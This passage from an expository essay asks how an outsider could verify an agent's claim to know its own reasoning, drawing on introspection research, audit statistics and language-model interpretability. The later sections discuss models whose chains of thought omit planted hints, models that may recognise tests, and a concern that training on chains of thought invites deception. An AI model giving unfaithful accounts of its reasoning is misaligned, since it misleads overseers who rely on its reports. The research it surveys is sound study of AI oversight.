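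if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

They proved that some coherent assignment of probabilities satisfies this principle for every sentence. The self-referential sentence then gets a probability of exactly one half, since any other value would again lead to a contradiction. The agent is certain that this probability lies between 0.49 and 0.51, and within any narrower interval around one half. But it is uncertain whether the probability is below one half, and gives that a probability of one half. So it knows its own probabilities to within any margin of error except zero. The proof shows only that such an assignment exists, and no computer program could calculate it.

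*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar result for a program that could in principle run. Every day the program assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own probabilities. The paper treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays one dollar if the sentence is true. The program is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited sum.

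For their introspection theorem, choose a sentence φₙ for each day n, an interval from aₙ to bₙ, and a margin δₙ that shrinks towards zero, all by an efficient procedure. There is then a sequence of error terms εₙ, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day:

- if the program's probability for φₙ lies inside the interval by more than δₙ, the program gives more than 1 − εₙ to the statement that it lies inside;
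- if the probability lies outside the interval by more than δₙ, the program gives less than εₙ to that statement.

If the program is given a new version of the self-referential sentence every day, the probabilities it assigns to these sentences approach one half. So in the limit, its estimates of its own current probabilities are almost never far off.

Both results concern only the probabilities an agent assigns. An agent may know that it gives rain a probability of 0.7 without knowing why, or whether 0.7 is a good forecast.

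### Why the agent still cannot certify itself

A coherent agent that satisfies the reflection principle cannot believe that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. If the agent's probability for the self-referential sentence were below one half, it would be certain of that, and so it would give the sentence a probability of one, which is a contradiction. Its probability is therefore not below one half, and the sentence is false. The agent can follow this reasoning too, but because it gives the sentence a probability of one half, it can give at most one half to the assumption that it is coherent and satisfies the principle. A sentence with 99% in place of one half lowers this maximum to 1%. Because the threshold can be as close to 100% as one likes, the agent must give the assumption a probability of zero, even though the assumption is true and the agent knows its own probabilities almost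 perfectly.

Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for how large a logical inductor's error term is on any particular day. They also prove that it remains a logical inductor if somebody changes its probabilities on any finite number of days, so its statements about itself could be nonsense for the first million days without violating the theorem. By day one million, the program may know its own probabilities well over 99% of the time, or hardly at all, and it cannot work out which from the theorem. To find out, someone would have to compare its predictions about its probabilities with the probabilities themselves.

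## What would an outsider need to verify the figure?

To verify a claim of 99%, an outsider needs ground truth, enough errors to tell 99% from a lower figure, and a sample that resembles the situations the claim covers.

### Can anyone check a report of a feeling?

Introspection, the first-person way of forming judgements about one's own mind, is hard for other people to check. *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science* (Mckilliam, 2025) compares it with judging the temperature of a pool. Two people who disagree about the pool can both dip their toes in, and if one says it is below 20°C and the other says it is above, at least one of them is wrong. But nobody can look into another person's mind, and two people who report different experiences may both be right, because their minds may differ.

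*Could Introspection Be Unreliable* points out that critics of introspection often complain both that nobody can test introspective reports scientifically and that psychologists have shown many of them to be false. These complaints cannot both be true of the same report, so it matters which reports an outsider can test.

Goldman (1997), in *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness*, argues against the traditional requirement that scientific evidence come only from methods that different investigators can use with the same result. This requirement seems to exclude introspection, but he observes that cognitive scientists regularly rely on introspective reports. He also rejects the weaker requirement that investigators be able to confirm publicly that a method is reliable.

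Piccinini (2010), in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*, replies that without the requirement, scientists could not exclude the study of auras, the coloured halos that some people claim to see around others. He agrees that a person has more direct access to her mental states than anyone else. But he treats her report as the data and the scientist as the observer, and several scientists can examine the same report, compare it with other evidence and correct it. He says Goldman's view lets an outsider reject a report only when the person contradicts herself. Piccinini would not discard even a contradictory report. One of the two statements is probably closer to the truth, so he would ask more questions, look for independent evidence and run more studies. He had already argued in *Data from Introspective Reports* (2003) that neither scepticism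 nor faith about such reports is warranted.

Piccinini shows that an outsider can study the same words as everyone else, but the outsider still needs something to compare them with. Goldman's position does not help someone who claims 99% either. Even if scientists may use reports whose reliability nobody has confirmed, a percentage is a claim about reliability, so verifying it requires confirming how reliable the reports are.

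*Calibrating Introspection* (Spener, 2015) looks for the missing comparison in people's abilities. A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy to her, and a diner judges how hungry he feels before ordering a large or a small pizza. Spener argues that it is rational to count such judgements as knowledge when doing so helps explain an ability. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher who doubts much of introspection, had compared introspection to a boastful person whom nobody corrects. Spener answers that people get plenty of correction, because they notice when the bird stays blurred or the pizza is too small.

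Spener's check is coarse, though. Diners often leave a bite on the plate or want a little more, so their success supports judgements such as "very hungry" but nothing much finer. A birdwatcher can focus binoculars whatever the size of the sharp region in the middle of the visual field, so success at focusing them can't settle how large that region is. Spener also accepts that a diner may simply order what worked last time, in which case a well-chosen pizza is no evidence about introspection. Her check also doesn't provide a count of the feelings that someone failed to notice, which a figure for coverage requires.

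### How thermometers came to be trusted

Early thermometer makers had no trusted thermometer to compare theirs with. Mckilliam discusses an argument that the philosopher Matthias Michel based on Hasok Chang's 2004 history of the subject. People first accepted thermometers because the readings agreed with sensations of hot and cold, but later they trusted the readings over the sensations. If you move one hand from hot water and the other from cold water into the same lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second, while the thermometer shows a single temperature. Michel concludes that researchers can correct one fallible measure with another without starting from a perfect one.

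Mckilliam accepts the conclusion but thinks the example is too easy. The sensations in the two hands contradict each other, so at least one must be wrong whatever the thermometer shows. People with blindsight do not contradict themselves in this way. They have damage to the visual part of the brain, but can locate and even identify things that they consistently deny seeing. An outsider has to decide whether their performance or their denial is the better guide to what they experience, and researchers are likely to decide according to the theory of consciousness they already favor.

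Mckilliam's own solution has two steps. First, across many cases, things that feel hotter also make fluids expand more, and the best explanation is that temperature causes both. Second, when touch and thermometer give conflicting results for a particular bucket, one looks for the best explanation of the conflict. If nobody can find anything that would have made the thermometer inaccurate, touch was probably wrong.

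He applies this to mental imagery. Most people say that when they imagine something they have an experience like weak seeing, but some report no images at all. Experimenters have found three physical effects that go with these reports:

- If a person sees a red grid with one eye and a green grid with the other, her experience alternates between them, and imagining one colour beforehand makes it more likely to appear first. Keogh and Pearson found almost no such effect in people who report no imagery.
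- Wicken and colleagues measured fear through the skin's electrical conductance. People without imagery reacted normally to frightening pictures but much less to frightening stories.
- Kay and colleagues found that the pupils of most people respond to the brightness of an imagined object, but not those of people who report no imagery.

If someone reports images but shows none of these effects, and the experimenters find no fault in their tests, she is probably wrong about her own experience. It is harder to judge someone who reports no images but shows all three effects, because she may be mistaken or her imagery may be unconscious. Mckilliam thinks further research could decide which, because people with unconscious imagery would form a third group, which should differ measurably from the other two.

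The evidence is recent, and not all of it agrees. Pounder and colleagues found that people who report weak imagery, like other people, take longer to rotate a shape in their minds the further they have to turn it. The method also uses most people's reports to correct those of a few, so it might not reveal a mistake that everybody makes. An outsider can use the method to show that a particular report is probably wrong, but not that 99% of a person's reports are right.

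### Which states leave a record

How much an outsider can check therefore depends on what the agent reports about.

| Subject of the report | What an outsider can compare it with |
|---|---|
| An error in a sum | The correct sum |
| A choice | A recording of what the agent chose |
| A change that an experimenter planted | The experimenter's notes |
| The vividness of a mental image | Physical effects that usually accompany imagery |
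| The exact feel of a passing mood | Little apart from further reports |

Even a complete record does not always settle whether a report is true. In *Self-Ignorance*, Schwitzgebel imagines Ralph, a philosophy professor who sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent. Yet the women in his classes rarely look bright to him, and he is more surprised when a woman makes a clever comment than when a man does. Schwitzgebel thinks it is not quite right to say either that Ralph believes women are as intelligent as men or that he doesn't. If so, an outsider who had watched Ralph all his life still could not mark his report that he believes it as true or false, and it is unclear how to count that report in a percentage.

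### Reading a model's activations

An outsider can record far more about a language model than about a person. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes long lists of numbers called activations, and anyone running the model can save them. But the numbers aren't labeled, so someone has to work out what they represent.

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, introduced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, describe how they work. One modified copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives an activation h and writes a short description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation ĥ. The researchers train the two together to bring ĥ as close to h as possible, and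 score them by

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the system does no better than one that always guesses the mean. The scores for three Claude models were about 0.6 to 0.8.

A good score is weak evidence that a description is correct, because the reconstructor only has to find the right activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an activation while giving a false account of what it does. In the same way, a host who sends a waiter to "the man with the champagne" may reach the right guest even if the man is drinking cider. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that 80% of the descriptions are true.

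A better test is to change an activation and see what the model does. In an experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They thought the model had represented Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced this representation with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". If they had misread the representation, the model probably would not have given that answer. But this kind of test takes a lot of human work for each prompt. They also located the representation in a simplified replacement for the model, so their explanation depends partly on how closely the replacement matches the original.

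Even a successful test can leave several interpretations open. Some of the autoencoders' descriptions suggested that a model believed somebody was testing it. When the researchers edited the prompts to make them more realistic, the measure changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that it would have changed in the same way if the activation represented only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a benchmark. An outsider checking a model's statement "I did not think this was a test" would need to know whether the activation represented a belief about being tested or only these features of the prompt.

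Activations can therefore provide ground truth for a narrow claim about a particular state whose effects someone has tested, but not a total for "my reasoning". Each of these autoencoders reads only one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, and misses whatever the other layers contain. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model it describes, so both may miss the same things.

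### How many errors does 99% require?

Suppose the outsider restricts the claim to errors and has a perfect record of them. If the agent notices each error independently with probability c, it notices all of n errors with probability cⁿ. An agent with coverage of exactly 99% gets a perfect score with probability 0.99ⁿ, and a worse agent does so less often. At the usual confidence level of 95%, the outsider wants such agents to get a perfect score no more than 5% of the time:

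0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

She therefore needs 299 known errors, and the agent must have noticed every one of them. For a claim of 99.9%, the same calculation gives 2,995. Statisticians approximate this calculation with the rule of three. If m is the small share of errors that the agent may miss, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3 ÷ m. This gives 300 and 3,000 for the two claims.

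| Known errors, all of them noticed | Lowest coverage not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 86.1% |
| 80 | 96.3% |
| 299 | 99.0% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Many truthful agents will fail a test that allows no misses. An agent with a true coverage of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of noticing all 299 errors, so a failure does not show that its claim was false. The outsider can allow for misses if she decides to do so in advance and collects more errors. She needs 473 errors to allow one miss and 628 to allow two.

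The outsider also has to find the errors, and the fewer errors an agent makes, the more decisions she has to audit to verify that it notices them. In the example of the agent that made 10,000 decisions, 4% were wrong, so she would have to audit about 7,475 decisions to find 299 errors. If the agent were wrong only once in 1,000 decisions, she would have to audit about 299,000.

Engineers face the same arithmetic when they test software that must almost never fail. If failures occur at random at a constant rate, engineers who want to show with 95% confidence that a program fails no more than once in a billion hours must run it for about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would reduce this to 340 years, provided the copies met the same variety of situations as the program would in use. Even then, test runs alone could not confirm the figure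 within a human lifetime.

The record also has to be more accurate than the claim. Suppose an auditor wrongly marks one in 1,000 of the agent's 9,600 sound decisions as errors, which adds about 10 false errors to the 400 real ones. Even if the agent noticed every real error and left the sound decisions alone, it would appear to have noticed only 400 of 410 errors, or 97.6%, and the auditor would reject a true claim of 99%.

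### Why a figure does not carry over to other tasks

The 299 errors have to be a random sample of the errors that the claim covers. If they all came from one misprinted price list, they would be little more than a single test repeated 299 times. The sample also has to match the mix of tasks. Suppose the agent makes only two kinds of error, and notices 90% of its arithmetic slips but only 10% of the errors it makes by misreading instructions. A sample with too large a share of arithmetic slips would then overstate how often the agent notices its errors.

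| | Slips in arithmetic | Misread instructions | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| **January** | 45 of 50 noticed | 35 of 350 noticed | 80 of 400, or 20% |
| **February** | 315 of 350 noticed | 5 of 50 noticed | 320 of 400, or 80% |

The agent's coverage quadruples in February only because it has more arithmetic to do. It is no better at noticing either kind of error. An outsider who knows the rate at which the agent notices each kind can work out the coverage for another mix, as long as the rates stay the same. She has no rate to use for a kind of error she has never seen.

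Even a rare kind of error can make a claim of 99% coverage false. If the agent never notices a kind that makes up 2% of its errors, its coverage cannot exceed 98%. A random sample of 299 errors would contain, on average, about three of a kind that makes up 1% of the total, but there is a 5% chance that it would contain none.

Schwitzgebel complains that philosophers discussing self-knowledge often generalize from unrepresentative cases, such as seeing red in good light or feeling pain after dropping a weight on a toe. He agrees that people are very unlikely to be wrong about these, but he also asks readers to picture the front of their house and say whether the chimney stays vivid while they think about the door, and whether every part of the image has a colour. Most people he has asked find such questions somewhat difficult, although they could easily answer similar questions about a book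 in front of them.

Descriptive Experience Sampling, which the psychologist Russell Hurlburt developed with collaborators, comes closer to a fair sample. Piccinini explains that the participant carries a device that beeps at random moments, writes down what she was experiencing just before each beep, and discusses her notes with an investigator the next day. The beeps prevent participants from choosing their best or most memorable moments. Schwitzgebel mentions a case in which someone often reported angry thoughts about his children at the beeps but sincerely denied having such thoughts often. The descriptions are still self-reports, though, so a fair sample does not by itself provide ground truth.

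Generalizing is at least as risky when the claim is about language models. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* warns against inferring a general ability from a few specific tests, because a model might have a separate mechanism for each kind of internal state. The essay's example is a model trained to count how often someone has duplicated its internal state from one position in a text to the next. The model might become excellent at this, but there is no clear reason to expect it to become good at reporting anything else about itself.

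Spener borrows Goldman's distinction between the conditions under which introspection works well and the subjects about which it tends to be accurate. A person may judge her hunger well when she is alert but badly when she is distracted, and some details of her hunger may escape her even when she is alert.

### When the reviewer misses errors too

An auditor rarely finds every error, but if she can assume that she and the agent find errors independently, she can estimate how many they both missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark some fish in a lake, release them and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch have marks, they conclude that they marked about a fifth of the fish in the lake.

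In the example, the agent correctly flagged 80 errors. Suppose an independent reviewer who has not seen the flags finds 100 errors, and 20 of them are among the 80. The agent noticed 20% of the reviewer's errors. If these are a fair sample of all the errors, the 80 it flagged are also about 20% of the total:

estimated total = 80 × 100 ÷ 20 = 400

estimated coverage = 80 ÷ 400 = 20%

The agent and the reviewer have found 160 different errors between them, so the estimate implies another 240 that neither found. The estimate is imprecise because chance affects the size of the overlap. With 20 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for coverage runs from about 13% to 29%, which puts the total between about 280 and 600.

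Independence matters more than precision here. Suppose the reviewer again finds 100 errors, but the agent also found 50 of them because both tend to catch easy errors, such as misspelled names. The estimated total falls to 80 × 100 ÷ 50, or 160, and the agent's coverage seems to be 50%. In fact there are still 400 errors, and coverage is 20%. The estimate implies that both missed only 30 errors, when they missed 270. A reviewer who concentrates on decisions that the agent did not flag creates the opposite bias. If this reduces the overlap to 10, the estimated total is 800 and coverage seems to be 10%.

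The difficulty becomes severe near 99%. If the reviewer finds 299 errors and the agent had flagged all of them, the result satisfies the rule of three. But she would get the same result if both of them caught every easy error and missed every difficult one.

She can avoid the assumption of independence by drawing decisions at random and checking each one thoroughly, whether or not the agent flagged it. In a random sample of 500 decisions from the example, she would expect to find 20 errors, and the agent would have flagged about four of them. That is enough to refute a claim of 99%. To confirm such a claim, she would need about 7,475 decisions, and her check would have to catch the difficult errors as well as the easy ones.

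## How accurate are people's and language models' accounts of why they acted?

An auditor can find that a decision was wrong without learning why the agent made it, because reasons leave no record to compare with the agent's account. An experimenter can create such a record by changing one influence and keeping everything else the same. If people then choose differently on average, the change influenced their choices, whatever they say about it.

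### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this method on everyday choices. In two studies in shops, they asked passers-by which of four items of clothing was the best quality. In one, 378 people compared four different nightgowns, and in the other, 52 people compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People tended to choose the item furthest to the right, and they chose the right-most stockings almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

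In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". Later they had to name, for example, a detergent. Across eight such tests, learning a related pair raised the frequency of the expected answer, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers.

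Some of the students who mentioned their mothers may have been right. On the average figures, half of the students who gave the expected answer would have given it without seeing the word pair, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson therefore divided the number of students who reported an influence by the estimated number who had been influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students say "Tide" after learning the pair, compared with 10 out of 100 who never saw it. The pair then influenced about 10 students. If 5 report an influence, the ratio is 50%, and if 15 do, it is 150%. The actual ratios for the eight words ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words nobody reported an influence, and for others more students reported one than had probably been influenced.

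People also reported influences that had no effect. In one study, students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. This made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the effect. In another study, people watched a film while a power saw ran outside. The noise did not lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of them said it had.

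People sometimes don't notice that their opinion has changed, so they don't see that there is anything to explain. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on busing children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups that shared an opinion, and a student working for the experimenters argued against it. Most of those who had supported busing now opposed it. The experimenters then asked them to recall their original opinion, reminding them that the answers would be checked. On average, these students recalled having opposed busing all along.

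None of this shows how often people are wrong about their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. But they add that they were bad at this, since their own predictions about which influences would have an effect were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### The observers

If the participants did not remember what had influenced them, their explanations must have come from somewhere else. To find the source, Nisbett and Wilson described the word-pair study to people who had not taken part and asked how likely each pair was to prompt the expected answer. These outsiders' guesses tended to agree with the participants' reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the pairs' real effects.

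Nisbett and Bellows made the comparison more thoroughly. They asked women to read the file of someone applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The file varied in whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee during her interview or had been in a serious car accident. They also led only some of the readers to expect to meet her. Each reader judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, and then said how the factors had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen a file read one-line descriptions of the factors and said how these would influence their own judgements.

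The table gives the correlations. A value of 1 means that two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that one tends to fall as the other rises.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
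| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but the observers did just as well, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three judgements, both groups were wrong in much the same way.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons judge which causes would be plausible, rather than remembering the process itself. Observers from the same culture find the same causes plausible. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people may only have asked herself why people in general enjoy parties, and then checked that none of her enemies had been there. A sincere and plausible self-report that does not draw on the process it describes is called a confabulation. It can be true, because plausible causes are often the real ones. For example, someone who judges a person to be intelligent may correctly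 cite that person's good academic record without any insight into her own thinking, because everyone knows that a good record suggests intelligence.

For this reason, Nisbett and Wilson proposed a stricter test of awareness, in which a correct report counts only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. By this standard, the readers' 0.94 is not evidence of self-knowledge.

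### What the critics changed

In 1978, Smith and Miller objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report, and stated their thesis in a form no experiment could refute. They also argued that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data of Nisbett and Bellows, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. They recommended asking under what conditions people have such access instead of whether they have it.

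Each correlation in the table uses only five averages, one for each factor. With so few points, the true value behind a correlation of 0.14 could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91, so we can't conclude that the readers had no insight. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If one reader liked the applicant more because of the spilled coffee, another liked her less, and both said so, the average report would be near zero. An observer could guess that average without knowing anything about either reader.

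*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that the similarity between observers' and participants' answers is ambiguous evidence. A driver who says she stopped because the light was red may remember seeing the light, even if a passenger would guess the same reason. The comparison is more informative when both groups are wrong, since insight should have made the participants more accurate. The 1981 paper also argues that the participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters expected. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly.

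*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision with its causes. A shopper may know that she compared the four pairs and judged the last one softest. She doesn't know why it seemed softest, but on this view introspection isn't supposed to reveal that.

In the most detailed reply, *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon propose that people can reliably report information they attended to and still hold in short-term memory. People do this best while thinking aloud during a task or immediately after it. If an experimenter asks about something they never attended to, they have nothing to remember and must infer an answer. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon recount, a boy had learned to tell from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune, but he said he didn't know how the winning patterns differed from the losing ones. When the experimenters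 pressed him, he gave a description that did not fit the patterns.

In tasks where people do attend to their reasons, Ericsson and Simon found the reports to be very consistent with behaviour. In a study by Schwartz, people sorted cards and explained each placement, and their reasons fitted what they had done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. An earlier experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp had seemed to show the opposite. When the experimenters rewarded correct placements, people put 71.8% of the cards in the right pile but stated a suitable rule on only 48.4% of the trials, as if they knew more than they could say. But there were only two piles, so anyone who didn't know the answer had a one in two chance of guessing it. If people knew the answer on a share k of the trials, then

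k + (1 − k) ÷ 2 = 0.718, so k = 0.436

They therefore knew the answer about as often as they could state the rule.

Ericsson and Simon also accept that reports leave things out. People report little of what they do automatically, and they say less when a task becomes difficult. These omissions don't discredit what a report contains, so a person who thinks aloud may have high report accuracy but low coverage. Even the strongest defence of self-reports therefore doesn't support a claim to monitor 99% of one's reasoning.

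An important part of Nisbett and Wilson's case still holds, though it is narrower than their theory. People can give fluent, sincere explanations that omit a real influence or include an imaginary one, particularly if they never attended to the influence or if it seems too trivial to matter. In choice blindness experiments, people have even defended choices they did not make. An explanation therefore needs to be checked against something other than how convincing it sounds.

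Nisbett and Wilson's results suggest one way the bias blind spot could arise. The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues introduced this term for people's tendency to see more bias in others than in themselves. A manager who wonders whether an applicant's looks influenced her will search her memory for such a thought and find none, but a person can be biased without having that thought. She can't search a colleague's memory, so she judges whether he is biased by looking at whom he hired.

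### Hints in a question

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Readers may take it as an account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers test whether that account is accurate much as Nisbett and Wilson tested their students' accounts. They plant a hint or a bias in a question, see whether it changes the answer, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

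Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then answers them again in new conversations with an added note that a professor favours a certain option. On 200 questions, the model switches to the professor's option, and in 60 of these cases its reasoning mentions the note. The disclosure rate is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%. If the model would have made 20 of the switches anyway, just from answering a second time, the note caused only about 180, and the rate could be as high as 33%. Nisbett and Wilson made the same kind of correction for students who would have said "Tide" without the word pair. Unlike them, the experimenter can give the same model the same question with and without the note, because it retains no memory of the other version.

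Turpin and colleagues studied unfaithful explanations of this kind in 2023. In 2025, Chen and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length before answering, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) cite both papers in *Self-Interpretability* and conclude that a chain of thought does not always reflect the factors that guide a model's answer. They also point out that such studies test whether a model mentions an influence unprompted, not whether it could report the influence if asked. A low disclosure rate therefore shows that the written reasoning often omits the influence, but the model may still have the information. A high rate would not by itself show that the model has information about itself that an equally informed observer lacks (privileged access), because the model might infer from common sense that a professor's opinion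 would sway it.

Plunkett and colleagues note that many researchers consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their chains of thought, even to make them disclose more, because this could give the models an incentive to deceive.

A model can also describe steps that it did not take. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who traced how a Claude model got from Dallas to Austin, also examined how it adds 36 and 59. When asked how it had found the sum, the model gave the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, write down 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. Inside the network, however, it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The schoolbook method is the explanation that a reader of textbooks would find most plausible, so the case resembles the students' remarks about detergent. But a single case is little evidence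 of how often models misdescribe their own calculations.

### Models that report their preferences

Plunkett and colleagues wanted to know what models can report when asked. They needed reasons that a model could not guess from common sense, so they made some up. They invented choices for 100 characters, with Macbeth choosing between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options in each choice differed in five attributes, and each attribute received a random weight w between −100 and 100. A character always prefers the option with the higher score

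w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

where each x is the value of an attribute on a common scale. If Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40, he likes high ceilings and small flats.

The experiment then had four steps:

1. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means that they trained them further on examples. The 5,000 examples showed the characters' choices but never the weights.
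2. They gave the models new pairs of options and estimated from the choices which weights each model was really using. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute. The models could not see any of their earlier choices.
4. They compared the reported weights with the ones estimated from the choices.

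They also put the questions in step 3 to the original models, which had not learned the preferences, to see how well a model could answer using common sense alone.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

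For the last row, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The training also helped the models report preferences that the researchers had not planted. When the models chose for 100 characters they had learned nothing about in the experiment, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues know of in a similar test with people is about 0.80. People can evidently report some of their reasons well, as Ericsson and Simon would expect when people deliberately compare a few attributes.

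The result is good evidence that these models could report something real about their choices, because random weights can't be guessed from common sense. But it doesn't show how the models did it. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have, as a side effect, taught the models to describe the weights correctly without introspection. The study also tested only choices between options with a few measurable attributes. And correlation ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still get a perfect correlation of 1.

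### Telling faithful reports from the inside

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) call a model's report of why it acted faithful if it matches what the model does, and grounded if it arises from the process it describes. A confabulation that happens to be true is faithful but not grounded.

A repeat of the preference experiment used Qwen3, a family of openly available models, with the largest model tested repeatedly during training. At an early checkpoint, its choices followed the planted weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). At a later checkpoint, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything. The model had learned to act on the preferences long before it could describe them. Two smaller models also learned to choose well, but their reports ended up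 negatively correlated with their choices.

The difference seems to depend on where in the network a model stores its preferences. Atkinson and colleagues removed, layer by layer, what the model had learned, and found that the later version stored its preferences five or six layers closer to the input. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model that had failed to report its preferences, and its reports became much more accurate. They suspect that preferences must be stored early enough for the parts of the network that produce descriptions to use them.

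This suggested a test that does not require reading the reports. Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-on components called adapters. In each pair, both adapters learned the same character's preferences, but one produced faithful reports and the other did not. For each adapter they estimated how much every part contributed to making choices, which gives a long list of numbers a, and how much it contributed to reporting, which gives a list b. They then calculated the cosine similarity

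(a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The average was 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. To check that the shared parts really mattered, they switched on only those parts that contributed most to one task and tested the adapter on the other. The faithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of the full effect.

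The test separates groups better than individual adapters. The scores had standard deviations of 0.26 and 0.10, so the groups overlap. If the scores followed normal curves, a cut-off of 0.4 would reject almost every unfaithful adapter but also about 59% of the faithful ones. A high score is therefore good evidence that a report is faithful, but a low score is only weak evidence that it is unfaithful. Atkinson and colleagues also needed preferences they had planted themselves to check whether the method worked. They don't know whether it would work for reasons more complicated than five weights, or for reports that nobody can check.

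The test may have correctly given some of the faithful adapters low scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these adapters could be "correct confabulators", which report their preferences accurately but through a process unrelated to how they choose. The readers in Nisbett and Bellows's study may have done the same when they correctly said that the applicant's academic record had made her seem intelligent.

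## What does a calibration test show about self-knowledge?

To check an agent's account of its reasons, an experimenter usually has to plant the reasons first. Confidence is easier to check, because anyone who has the correct answers can compare the agent's stated chances of being right with how often it was right. But an agent can do well on such a test without knowing which of its answers are wrong.

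### How the test works

1. The agent answers many questions and states, for each answer, the probability that it is right.
2. The tester marks every answer as right or wrong.
3. She groups the answers by stated confidence, for example all those between 0.8 and 0.9.
4. For each group, she compares the average confidence with the share of answers that were right.

The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the groups:

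calibration error = Σ (nₖ ÷ N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, aₖ is the share of them that were right, cₖ is their average confidence, and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an agent gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.9 and gets 80% of them right, and gives 40 answers with a confidence of 0.6 and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06.

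The result of a calibration test depends on how the tester groups the answers. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence in half its answers and gets 85% of them right, then states 85% confidence in the other half and gets 95% of them right. It is more confident where it is less accurate, but a tester who puts all the answers in one group will find an average confidence of 90%, a success rate of 90% and no error. Small groups can instead show errors that are due only to chance. A perfectly calibrated agent that is right 70% of the time will show an average gap between confidence and success rate of about 11 percentage points in groups of ten answers, and about 4 points in groups of 100.

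### Three agents with the same accuracy

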